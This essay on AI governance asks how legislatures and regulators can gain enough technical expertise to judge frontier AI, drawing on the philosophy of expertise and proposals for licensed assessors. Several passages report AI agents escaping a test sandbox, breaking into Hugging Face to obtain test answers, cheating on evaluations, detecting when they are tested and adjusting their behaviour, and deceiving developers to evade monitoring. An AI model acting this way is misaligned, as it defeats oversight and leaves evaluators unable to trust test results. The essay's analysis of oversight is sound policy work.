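# Technical expertise in the legislatures and regulators that oversee frontier AI

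## Which public bodies oversee frontier AI and what they must judge

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, known as developers, train these models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Governments take an interest because a model that writes good software can also help people break into computer networks, and because models sometimes act in ways their developers did not intend. Whether a model is dangerous is largely a technical question, and many of the people best placed to answer it work for the developers. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes a "major knowledge gap" between the companies and governments.

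A public body has technical competence if it can reach a sound judgement on a technical question, either through its own staff or by making good use of outside expertise. A regulator that employs few AI researchers can meet this definition if it knows whom to ask and how to evaluate the answer.

### Legislatures, regulators and testing institutes

Legislatures write the rules for frontier AI. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, but the US Congress has not. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that several bills were in circulation in September 2026 and none had a critical mass of support. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan want to make large developers publish their safety frameworks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal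 want the Energy Department to run a testing programme for advanced AI. A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. These proposals call for very different amounts of expertise in government. Officials need little expertise to receive a published framework, but an order to shut down a model is defensible only if somebody has judged the danger correctly.

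The main example of a regulator that enforces the rules is the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 it has enforced the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models, which require providers of the most advanced ones to deal with risks such as cyberattack, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

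Testing institutes study the models but have no power to compel anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release and briefs policymakers on the results. Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and began as the US AI Safety Institute. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* explains that its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), reflects an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of what models can do and how they behave, focusing on cyber, biological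 and chemical risks, under the mandate set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It is also industry's main point of contact in the US government.

AISI cannot make a company disclose anything, change a model or hold back a release, and companies can withdraw their cooperation whenever they like, as Rost (2026) points out when comparing six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*.

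### Four technical judgements

One task is to set the legal threshold for how much harm an incident must do before a developer has to report it. The laws in California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a "critical safety incident", and one of its categories requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena think this threshold is far too high, since a government would hardly need a report to learn of such an event. The figure of 50 is a political choice, but choosing a lesser event that would give warning of a disaster takes technical judgment. Legislators would have to name something observable, such as the theft of a model, and have grounds for thinking that it indicates danger.

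Officials must also decide whether a safety report supports its conclusion. Developers publish system cards, which report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Suppose a developer records in a system card that a model failed every attempt at a certain kind of cyberattack, and concludes that release is safe. The model may still be able to carry out the attack. Rost notes that tests can establish that a capability is present but cannot prove it absent. Recent models can also detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. A competent reader would want to know how hard the testers tried, what tools they gave the model, and whether they checked for such adjustments.

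Public bodies must also judge whether a test measured the risk it was meant to measure. A case from outside AI shows how easily an audience can get this wrong. In July 1984 Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board crashed a train at high speed into a flask for spent nuclear fuel, on television, to demonstrate that it could move such fuel safely by rail. The flask survived, and the board's chairman told viewers that if this did not convince them, nothing would. But there were no rails beyond the point of impact, and the wagon under the flask had no wheels. Rails might have pierced the flask, and wheels might have dug into the ground and made the impact worse. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) uses the case to argue that only experts could see what these details meant. An audience can also be too quick to conclude that a test failed. In December 1984 NASA and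 the US aviation regulator crashed an airliner to test a fuel that was supposed to resist fire. The aircraft burned and newspapers called the fuel a failure, although the crash had been more violent than planned and, according to experts, some passengers could have escaped.

AI models sometimes cheat on the tests used to evaluate them. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of agents built on two of its models. The agents ran in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. They found an unknown flaw in the software, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test. A score obtained this way would reveal much more about their hacking ability than about their skill at the set tasks. Arnold and Llerena cite a report in which METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found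 that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks.

The same break-in raised the questions of whether an incident calls for intervention and whether OpenAI even had to report it to a government. Three of the four categories of incident in the American state laws require actual harm of a kind that the breach did not cause. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Each of these conditions is open to dispute. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may simply have used every means available to finish the task. OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, but not the hacking of a real company. It is also unclear how much one break-in with limited damage reveals about the risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena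 conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. They also object that the drafting is circular, because officials often cannot tell whether the conditions hold until they have the information that a report would give them.

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as the law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to health, property or the environment, but many of its terms are vague or undefined, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2025). *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI filed no formal report on a further incident, known as RubyGems, although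 the AI Office knew of it and was in touch with the company, Euractiv revealed in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. By October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

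### Four shortages

When a public body handles such a question badly, critics tend to say that it lacks expertise, by which they can mean at least four different things.

A public body may lack skilled people, information, time or authority, and each shortage needs a different remedy. Without skilled people, nobody on its staff can follow a developer's argument or find the gap in it. Without information, even an excellent researcher cannot say how difficult it was to escape from OpenAI's sandbox, because that depends on how OpenAI built it. Time is short because, as Collins and Evans observe, politics moves faster than scientific consensus. Officials have to decide whom to believe while the experts still disagree, and extra staff will not remove that difficulty. Without authority, a body's staff may understand a danger and be unable to do anything about it. Raising salaries does not give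 a body access to a company's records, and a right to inspect those records is of little use unless someone on staff can interpret them.

AISI has over a hundred technical staff and tests models before their public release, but it cannot stop a release. The EU AI Office can demand access to a model and punish a refusal, but the unit that uses these powers had only 36 people when they took effect on 2 August, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Office did not yet have enforcement powers over model providers when news of the Hugging Face breach came out a few days earlier, in July. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese outlet Yicai. Bastians and Herbosch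 write that OpenAI also disclosed the events to the AI Office. Whichever account of the timing is right, the new powers gave the Office authority and a better claim to information, but did not by themselves give it more staff.

### Contributory and interactional expertise

Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise, which is useful for deciding how much skill these people need and whether a regulator must be able to train a frontier model in order to judge one. Contributory expertise is enough skill to contribute to the work of a field. A 2008 American Scientist review of their later book gives the example of someone able to perform experiments in a specialised science; in AI, it would be someone able to train or test a model. Interactional expertise is enough command of a field's language to hold an interesting conversation with its practitioners, without being able to do what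 they do.

Collins took the idea partly from his years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, when he found that he could talk physics with them although he was not a physicist. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether the team understood the noise in its small prototype well enough to build machines a hundred times longer. Collins relied on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist, and Barish had a potentially decisive reply. Collins was in a similar position to an official who questions a developer with the help of a critic from inside the company.

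Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that someone who has learned only the language of a practice can understand it as well as practitioners do when making technical judgements. If that is right, a regulator could judge frontier models well without building any. People acquire this understanding, called interactional expertise, through immersion in practitioners' talk, so a short course on machine learning for civil servants would not be enough. Collins and Evans suggest that it also decays without continued contact. They call the strongest form of their hypothesis a bold conjecture that may be wrong, and warn against claiming interactional expertise to join technical debates without showing where it came from. A philosophical critique, *On interactional expertise*, argues that the category is too loose because it puts activists, journalists and some science administrators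 on the same footing.

With those cautions, reading a safety report seems to need interactional expertise, the first of the four judgements to consider. The official must know which questions to ask and recognise an evasive answer, but need not have trained a model. Whoever drafts the technical part of a threshold needs the same kind of expertise, while how much harm society will tolerate is for elected politicians to decide. Judging a test is harder. An official with interactional expertise could probably see why missing rails matter once somebody had mentioned them. Noticing their absence from a polished report is more likely to take someone who has built tests, and repeating the test certainly does. Judging an incident needs both kinds of expertise, because practitioners must reconstruct what the agents did before a lawyer who can talk to those practitioners decides whether it amounts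 to deception under the statute.

A public body can borrow contributory expertise, but only up to a point. After the Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills of Cumbria, government scientists largely ignored the local sheep farmers, who knew things about the animals and the land that the scientists did not. Collins and Evans infer that when two groups of experts need to pool what they know, at least one must be able to speak the other's language, and that only this group can take responsibility for combining the knowledge. On this view, a regulator that hires outside testers would still need some interactional expertise of its own. Politicians without any can do something more modest, which Collins and Evans call discrimination. They can ask whether a claim is consistent, whether it is suspiciously self-serving, and whether the person making it has been unreliable before. The television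 audience of 1984 seems to have exercised this kind of judgment when it found the chairman unconvincing.

### Corrigible AI and its overseers

The competence of overseers would matter more if developers succeeded in making AI corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, redirection and shutdown by those who oversee it. Rost takes the term from Soares and colleagues, who use it for an agent that cooperates with corrective intervention, and extends it to institutions, which need the authority to compel changes as well as the technical means. Such an agent is designed not to resist sound orders, but it would not resist mistaken ones either. If officials misread a test and had a useful safeguard removed, or saw no reason to halt a dangerous model, its cooperation would not correct the error. Even if the kill switch in the Lieu and Moran bill worked perfectly, somebody at the Department of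 Homeland Security would have to decide when to use it, perhaps at short notice and with little information beyond the developer's own account.

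## The case for public experts and the case for expert advice

An official with the power to shut down an AI system will want help interpreting the developer's safety report. Two camps agree that public bodies should keep the final judgement about frontier AI, but they disagree about who should provide that help. One camp wants governments to employ their own experts. The other thinks good advice from scientists outside government is enough.

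### The case for public experts

"Staff up" is the advice to Congress from Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, an essay for the Revolving Door Project, a group that scrutinises the US executive branch. Moran wants Congress to rebuild the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the in-house body that advised it on science and technology from the 1970s until 1995. OTA gave lawmakers "a good source of information besides the industry itself", he writes, and without it Congress is "frequently befuddled". The argument behind the slogan runs roughly as follows:

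1. The questions that overseers of frontier AI must answer are technical.
2. Most outside experts on those questions work for developers or depend on them.
3. So only experts on the public payroll can give disinterested answers.
4. Government lacks such experts because it chose not to pay for them, and it can choose differently.

It takes technical work to find out how OpenAI's agents got out of their sandbox, and lawmakers face more and more such questions. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* reports that legislators in 48 US states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026 alone. The case for giving officials access to technical expertise rests only on the claim that they cannot answer these questions well without it. Expertise does not settle the questions by itself, since no test result can establish how many deaths should trigger a duty to report.

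The complaint that outside experts have a stake in the answer is older than OTA. In the 1960s Senator Bartlett of Alaska objected that committees took advice from "the very scientists who will spend the money", as quoted in OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. When OTA was about to close, Representative Amo Houghton, one of its Republican defenders, called it an "honest broker" and told The New York Times (1995) that other advice often carried the bias of whoever gave it. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) applies the complaint to AI advisers with something to sell, saying Congress should not have to rely on "the sparknotes" (study guides that students use instead of reading the book) "from a salesman".

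Moran supports this premise with a count of technology lobbyists, but lobbyists are not scientists, and some university researchers take no money from developers. The premise is more plausible if dependence includes access. A researcher who wants to test an unreleased model needs its developer's permission, and may hesitate to annoy the people who grant it. The problem also extends beyond industry. Zach Graves, a policy specialist at a conservative technology non-profit, said in Washington Monthly's *How Congress Got Dumb on Tech—and How It Can Get Smart* that think tanks "have donors and ideologies" and that the quality of their work varies a lot.

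The third premise, that only staff experts are disinterested, is too strong. Public employees have superiors with political interests. Staff at the US government's testing centre for AI now report to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The argument would be nearly as strong with a more modest premise, that staff experts have interests of their own but their careers need not depend on the company whose model they are judging. A public body that hears from both kinds of expert can at least compare their advice.

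The evidence for the budget premise is better. Congressional committees employ just over half as many staff as at their peak in the early 1990s, according to Lenhart (2026), in *Congressional Staffing Is the Biggest Tech Policy Problem No One Talks About*. The staff of the House science committee shrank by nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, blames caps on hiring and salaries, thin funding, and recruitment that does not look for scientists. OTA was cheap. Its last full budget was $21.97 million, with 190 employees, according to *On the Edge* (1995), a report by the American Institute of Physics' policy news service. That was less than 1% of a legislative budget of $2.4 billion, from which congressional leaders wanted to cut $200 million. In 2019 a proposal to restart the office asked for $6 million. Cato Unbound's *Technical Expertise Is Just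 the Tip of the Iceberg* (2019) pointed out that two regulators that deal with technology, the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission, had a combined budget 127 times that amount. The essay argued more broadly that Congress lacks expertise and staff of every kind, so a revived OTA would fix only a small part of the problem.

Congress could reverse these choices, but it has often made them again. According to a 2025 commentary in The Hill, one House committee released a bill to slash funding for Congress's own experts on the same day that another held a hearing called "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why US AI Must Lead". Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become Speaker in January 2027, has promised that Congress will check the executive branch again, but Lenhart complains that his priorities include no plan to rebuild Congress's staff. However, members of both parties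 are backing a new bill to revive OTA, according to Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*. Representative Nathaniel Moran, the co-author of the kill switch bill, is also hiring a fellow to work only on AI. This appears to be the first such job in any House member's personal office, as Irwin reports in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran’s office a sign Congress is...* (2026).

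Others who hold this view are more concerned with the executive branch. In October 2026, Mary Ellen Callahan argued in Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* that any joint effort on AI has to involve "rebuilding the government's expertise" and that the work cannot wait. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) ask Congress for a new expert agency. They compare the government's situation to technical debt, the buildup of shortcuts in software that makes later changes harder. Governments accumulate "regulatory debt" when they handle a new technology with laws written for something else. For example, in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. An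 agency with its own rules and staff could have tested the models and published its reasons, which even a good adviser to a senator cannot do.

### The case for expert advice

Those who favour advice can begin by asking who should decide. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, addressed this question in a lecture in Chile in March 1985, published as *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985). He argued against guardianship, the idea that a small group of exceptionally qualified people should rule. Guardians would need technical knowledge, an understanding of what is good for the public, and the will to pursue it. Dahl found the idea in Plato, in Confucius and in Lenin's doctrine of the vanguard party. He tested it on nuclear weapons, which seemed to suit it best because few matters are as complicated and none has larger consequences.

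He went through five questions about nuclear weapons, drawing on a 1983 pastoral letter from the American Catholic bishops: whether a nuclear war can ever be justified, whether a country may threaten one in order to prevent it, when, if ever, it may use the weapons, against which targets, and when it would be better to surrender. Each question has a technical part. For example, someone who thinks that any use of nuclear weapons would probably lead to all-out war, and that all-out war is indefensible, must conclude that using them first is wrong. A strategist might help estimate how likely that escalation is. Even the distinction between military and civilian targets partly breaks down when examined. In a German war game of 1962, the players chose only military targets, and the simulated attacks killed between 10 and 15 million people.

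But whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than estimates of how probable the outcomes are. It also depends on how good or bad one thinks those outcomes are, and on whether one would rather pursue the best outcome or avoid the worst. Dahl saw no reason to think that the few people who made American nuclear policy were especially good at the moral part of this judgement, and thought their specialisation might even have dulled their moral sense.

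The argument applies fairly directly to AI. A scientist may be able to estimate the chance that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon, but has only one vote, like everybody else, on whether a country should accept that chance for the sake of faster medical research. Shaveko, a later critic, replies to Dahl in *The democracy and substantive justice* that governing takes virtues and competences that some people have developed more than others. That may be true, but it would not follow that machine-learning researchers are those people.

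Dahl's argument is a good one against letting experts decide but a much weaker one against employing them, because a senator briefed by a staff scientist still makes the decision. Dahl also stresses that the moral and empirical parts of a decision are closely connected. A senator with a bad estimate of a risk will probably make a bad decision about whether to accept it, so supporters of outside advice have to show that it can give officials good estimates.

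Members of Congress made that claim when they closed OTA, arguing that lawmakers could get technical assessments from experts in their own districts, from think tanks and from the National Academy of Sciences, according to Nextgov's *Holt decries loss of science advice* (2006). Some observers added that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, which also serve Congress, could take over OTA's work. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee, granted that OTA had done "a pretty decent job" on some long-term studies but complained that its reports took too long.

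Eleven years later, two members of Congress disagreed about the result. Rush Holt, a Democrat, called the closure a serious loss. Vern Ehlers, a Republican, said that Congress had managed "not particularly well, but not particularly badly either", according to AIP's account of a 2006 hearing. Both men were physicists, so neither was quite the kind of member who finds it hardest to consult experts directly.

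Expert advice has advantages besides saving money. Scientists who train models today know things that a civil servant who left the field three years ago does not, and interactional expertise fades without contact with practitioners. A committee that needs to understand sandboxes in July and biological risk in September can call different experts each time, while a small permanent staff cannot match that range.

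Two proposals from 2026 would organise such advice. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, wants Congress to create a bipartisan commission and give it six months to make a first report. Its members would be the leaders of the relevant congressional committees, former officials, representatives of the public interest and of business, including AI developers, and independent experts. Baird sets it four questions:

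- What is the federal government's role, and which capabilities does it have or urgently need?
- What are the responsibilities of those who develop and deploy AI, and how should government enforce them?
- How should information about risks pass between developers, agencies and allied countries?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including agreements with China?

Baird's precedents suggest that a commission could work quickly. After the Cold War, when some in Congress thought the CIA had outlived its purpose, a commission proposed turning the intelligence agencies towards new threats such as terrorism. In April 2002 the Markle Foundation, which Baird then ran, convened a task force on how those agencies shared information. It had a blueprint within six months. Agencies began to carry out its recommendations, and the 9/11 Commission later incorporated them. But the earlier commission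 and the task force dealt mainly with the organisation of government, a subject on which former officials are experts. A commission on AI would also have to decide how dangerous the models are, and even a report finished in six months would start to become outdated when the next model came out. Baird seems to recognise part of this difficulty, since the first question is what the government must build for itself, and the essay calls for embedded independent reviewers and government safety review without waiting for the commission.

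The Center for American Progress, where Baird is a senior fellow, has proposed a joint select committee, a special panel of members from both chambers. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) focuses on one danger, automated AI research and development, in which AI systems build their successors. It considers the threat serious and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. The committee would have an advantage over a commission because its members could write and vote on bills. However, they would be politicians who would have to learn about automated research mostly from witnesses.

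### A senator and two scientists

*Scientific Advice to the House* quotes a 1998 passage in which Representative James Sensenbrenner described how each side of a scientific dispute in Congress brings its own scientists, who interpret the same data differently and face accusations of having an agenda. Legislators who hear such conflicting testimony still have to decide which scientists to believe.

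*Experts* (Goldman 2001) is the standard philosophical treatment of how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. A novice either has no opinions on the subject or does not trust them enough to use them in judging the experts. The novice has no time to become an expert and must choose between two who contradict each other. Goldman asks whether the novice can do better than trust one of them blindly, and examines five kinds of evidence for making the choice.

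Suppose a senator hears testimony from two AI scientists. One says the next generation of models carries a serious risk of catastrophe, and the other says the risk is negligible.

The senator can start with their arguments. Many of the statements in them will be what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot check whether they are true. If the pessimist cites a test in which a model behaved differently once it detected that it was being tested, the senator cannot tell whether the test was sound or how much it proves. The senator may still be able to infer indirectly who knows more. If the optimist has a reply to every point the pessimist makes, and the pessimist never has a reply to the optimist, the optimist probably knows more. Goldman considers this a reasonable but inconclusive sign. He warns against giving much weight to quick and smooth answers, because a well-coached witness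 can give those without knowing more.

The senator could also ask what other scientists think. It is natural to suppose that each additional scientist who agrees with the optimist makes the optimist more credible, but Goldman shows with a little probability theory that this depends on how they came to agree. Let H be the claim that the risk is negligible. The optimist's belief in H supports H to the extent that the optimist would be likelier to hold it if it were true than if it were false. When a colleague agrees, the support becomes

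[P(optimist believes H | H true) ÷ P(optimist believes H | H false)] × [P(colleague agrees | optimist believes H, H true) ÷ P(colleague agrees | optimist believes H, H false)]

Suppose, for illustration, that the optimist would believe H 90% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. The first ratio is then 3. An equally reliable and fully independent colleague contributes another 3, for a combined ratio of 9. But if the colleague agrees with the optimist 80% of the time whether or not H is true, the second ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, and the combined ratio stays at 3. Adding a hundred such colleagues would not change it, even if they sometimes disagree with the optimist, because their agreement does not depend on whether H is true. Counting experts can therefore mislead the senator, and when opinion is divided, a small group of independent scientists may deserve more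 weight than a large group that shares its sources.

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since the people who award a degree or a post have judged that the candidate has mastered their methods and accepts what they consider the basic facts. Credentials would help the senator dismiss a charlatan, but they would not help much in choosing between two witnesses who both have doctorates and long publication lists.

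A novice can often find out about an expert's interests and biases without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a 1999 study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may sponsor studies of the drugs they expect to do well, so the gap does not prove that their researchers were wrong, but it is large enough that a senator should ask who pays each witness. Goldman worries more about a bias that affects a whole field, which an outsider can hardly see. For example, a research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding. The same suspicion could apply to researchers whose grants depend on worry about AI and to those whose salaries depend on selling it.

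Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. A novice cannot now check a prediction of an eclipse in 2130, but anyone standing outside on the day can see whether it was right. Similarly, the senator can ask what each scientist predicted years ago about matters that are now public knowledge, such as whether an agent would break out of a test environment and into another company's computers. A witness who was repeatedly right about questions with many possible answers was probably not guessing.

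But the disputed prediction is about a catastrophe that has not happened. A pessimist who puts the risk at 5% a year would give ten years without a disaster about a 60% chance, and an optimist who puts it at 0.1% would give them a 99% chance. Ten such years would therefore favour the optimist by a factor of only about 1.65, and the senator has to vote long before then. Success in predicting what models can do is better than nothing, but it does not show that somebody can estimate the chance of disaster.

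If the industry pays most of the experts, agreement among them is no longer a reliable guide to whom to trust. Scientists at the same company have read the same internal test results and heard the same arguments, so their opinions are not independent, and those who move between companies take their opinions with them. Credentials become unreliable for the same reason, particularly where the most impressive credential in the field is a job at a leading developer. If both witnesses are paid by developers, the senator cannot use their interests to choose between them, but would still have grounds for trusting both of them less.

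Baird argues that the AI industry's warnings deserve belief because they come from its own engineers and executives, and industries do not usually ask for regulation or warn that their products could be catastrophic. Testimony against one's own interest is usually good evidence, but here it is hard to tell where the companies' interests lie. Some of the executives who warn of danger also support a regulator run by the industry itself, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump in private that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. To judge these warnings, the senator would need to know which rules would help which company.

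Experts' arguments are still useful evidence, but less reliable, because a developer can afford to coach its witnesses and can give them unpublished results. A critic who has never seen those results cannot rebut them, so the optimist might win the exchange through better access alone. Only the track record is largely unaffected by who pays, since a salary cannot change what somebody predicted in 2023. But on catastrophic risk, it is also the thinnest of the five kinds of evidence.

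Goldman's conclusion is mixed, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom", and he was not writing about a field where one industry employs most of the experts. *Living with Ignorance* considers the harder case in which every expert may be biased or have interests that differ from the listener's, and suggests that this may be the usual situation. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees with Goldman that novices should not expect to settle the disputed question themselves, because experts have too great an advantage from their training.

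### Telling good advice from bad

A senator is a little less helpless than Goldman's novice. Goldman notes that a juror cannot look up the records of the expert witnesses in a trial. A senator has months, and can send somebody to find old predictions, trace who trained whom, and work out which of ten agreeing scientists ran their own tests. This is the discrimination that Collins and Evans think people outside a field can exercise, and much of it takes persistence more than technical skill. But somebody has to do the work, and persistence is not always enough, because it often takes technical knowledge to judge whether a vague prediction from 2023 has come true or whether two sets of tests were really independent.

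Outside advice also requires staff to arrange it. The Brennan Center argues that Congress's lack of staff restricts its access to outside experts, because staff choose the witnesses. In a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff that the Brennan Center cites elsewhere, 81% said that access to high-quality nonpartisan expertise was very important, and 24% were very satisfied with what they had. The survey took place two decades after Congress decided that it could simply ask scientists. It covered policy expertise in general, so it does not show how well Congress gets advice on AI, but it hardly suggests that outside experts had filled the gap.

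The Federation of American Scientists' *Creating a Science and Technology Hub in Congress* proposes, as a compromise, a hub that would connect Congress with outside experts, collect research and explain it to members and staff. In Collins and Evans's terms, the hub would supply interactional expertise and rely on outsiders for contributory expertise. Supporters of advice could accept this fairly easily, although the hub would still need to employ some experts.

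They might reply that a well-balanced commission can do the sorting instead. Baird's would include independent experts, who could question the developers' scientists in technical terms. But the members of Congress who make the appointments must first decide who counts as independent and who counts as an expert, and if they are novices, they face Goldman's problem before the commission has met. Outside advisers also do not always remain independent of the officials they serve. *Advice and Dissent*, a study of scientists who advise the US government, describes how they look to experienced officials for guidance and rather uncritically adopt the officials' habits of confidentiality and team spirit.

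Supporters of public experts think a public body with none of its own cannot reliably tell good advice from bad, and will tend to believe the most fluent speakers or the most numerous side. Supporters of expert advice think it can, if it hears opposing experts in public and finds out who pays them. Hiring staff experts does not remove this problem, because a body with no experts must still choose the first one. But it can check references and watch that person work for a year, whereas a committee hearing two witnesses has an afternoon to judge them.

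## The case for licensed private assessors

Officials who find it hard to choose a good expert could instead license organisations of experts and watch how they perform. These private assessors would do the technical work of judging frontier AI, developers would pay for it, and the government would supervise the assessors. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first published the idea in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2.

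Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, identify two shortcomings in how governments approach AI. The first is a "technical deficit", because legislatures and regulators cannot turn their aims into technical requirements fast enough. Most governments have responded by leaving the details to industry standards bodies, and this creates a "democratic deficit" because engineers end up making choices about values. A 2021 report from an international standards body, for example, treats bias in AI largely as a matter of statistical measures, whereas courts weigh evidence, under laws that voters can change, to decide whether an employer has discriminated. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to decide what regulation should achieve, and competing private bodies to work out how to achieve it. Dahl's objection to rule by experts has little force against this division of labour, since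 the public would still choose how much risk to accept.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) adapts the idea to frontier developers and makes it voluntary. Clark and Ball both have a connection to the outcome. Clark's company is one the assessors would judge, and Ball was a fellow at Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for such laws.

### From statute to certificate

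Ball's version would work roughly like this:

1. The legislature names the harms it wants to prevent, chiefly physical injury and loss of property, and creates a commission.
2. The commission licenses several private assessors after checking their technical and legal credibility and their independence from industry.
3. Each assessor publishes its own standards for safety and security.
4. A developer that wants a certificate chooses an assessor, which audits it once a year against those standards.
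5. The certificate protects the developer from certain lawsuits, and the assessor can withdraw it if the developer stops complying.
6. The commission audits the assessors, renews their licences periodically, and can revoke the licence of an assessor that has been negligent, for example by ignoring a developer's breaches.

The commission would include officials such as the director of NIST, along with members appointed by Congress and the president, ideally from universities and research. Ball would give it no general rulemaking power, so that politicians could not use it to pursue other aims.

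Hadfield and Clark would require developers to buy an assessor's services and let assessors impose requirements and collect fines. Developers could choose their assessor and switch. Assessors would compete on cost and efficiency but, in theory, not on how well they protected the public, because an assessor that missed the government's targets would lose its licence. For self-driving cars, the government might set a maximum accident rate. One assessor might require access to the vehicles' data and use machine learning to spot dangerous driving, while another might use a different method. Officials would not have to understand either method in detail, since they could count the accidents among each assessor's clients.

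Hadfield and Clark also apply the plan to the danger that somebody will use a frontier model to make a biological weapon. The government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed company for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. A group of experts would license these companies. Nobody knows yet how to measure this risk well, so the experts would begin with the general principle that an applicant's work must justify "high confidence" that terrorists could not get significant help from the model, even with the most advanced attacks. The experts would decide what counted as high confidence, re-examine the licensed companies often, and replace the principle with more specific tests as they learned. Non-profits that already test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, could raise money and grow into the role.

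### What a developer gets for joining

A voluntary scheme has to give developers a reason to join, and Ball proposes protection from tort liability, the legal responsibility to compensate people one has wrongfully harmed. Suppose a criminal uses a model to defraud thousands of people. Under American law, the victims might be able to sue the developer for failing to take reasonable care. Under Ball's proposal, they could not sue a certified developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

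The protection covers only misuse by others. Ball would keep a developer liable if its own model escaped from a test environment and harmed outsiders, so a certificate would not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face. Civil rights and consumer protection laws would also still apply.

Ball also thinks the protection is fair. A phone company does not compensate the victims of fraud committed by phone, and he expects AI to be just as basic to everything people do. He imagines a world in which humans have the minds of apes until somebody finds a spring whose water gives the drinker full human intelligence, and starts selling it. If the seller were liable for everything that people later did with that intelligence, the seller would soon have to stop. But a phone company cannot easily recognise and block a fraudulent call, whereas a developer can train a model to refuse many harmful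 requests and can monitor how customers use it. The analogy is therefore a better argument against unlimited liability than against any liability. Ball does allow for weaker versions of the protection. It might not cover incidents that cause $500 million or more in damage, or a court might merely presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care until the victim proved otherwise.

Ball also objects that lawsuits would let judges and juries "with no particular expertise on the topic" write the first real standards for AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, has more faith in the courts. Dickinson agrees with Ball that regulators cannot learn enough about a fast-moving technology and tend to fall under the influence of large companies, but concludes that legislatures should mostly leave new technologies to the general law of torts, contracts and crime. Courts have the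 advantage of ruling on harms that have already happened, but this also makes them a poor safeguard against a catastrophe.

### Several assessors or one regulator

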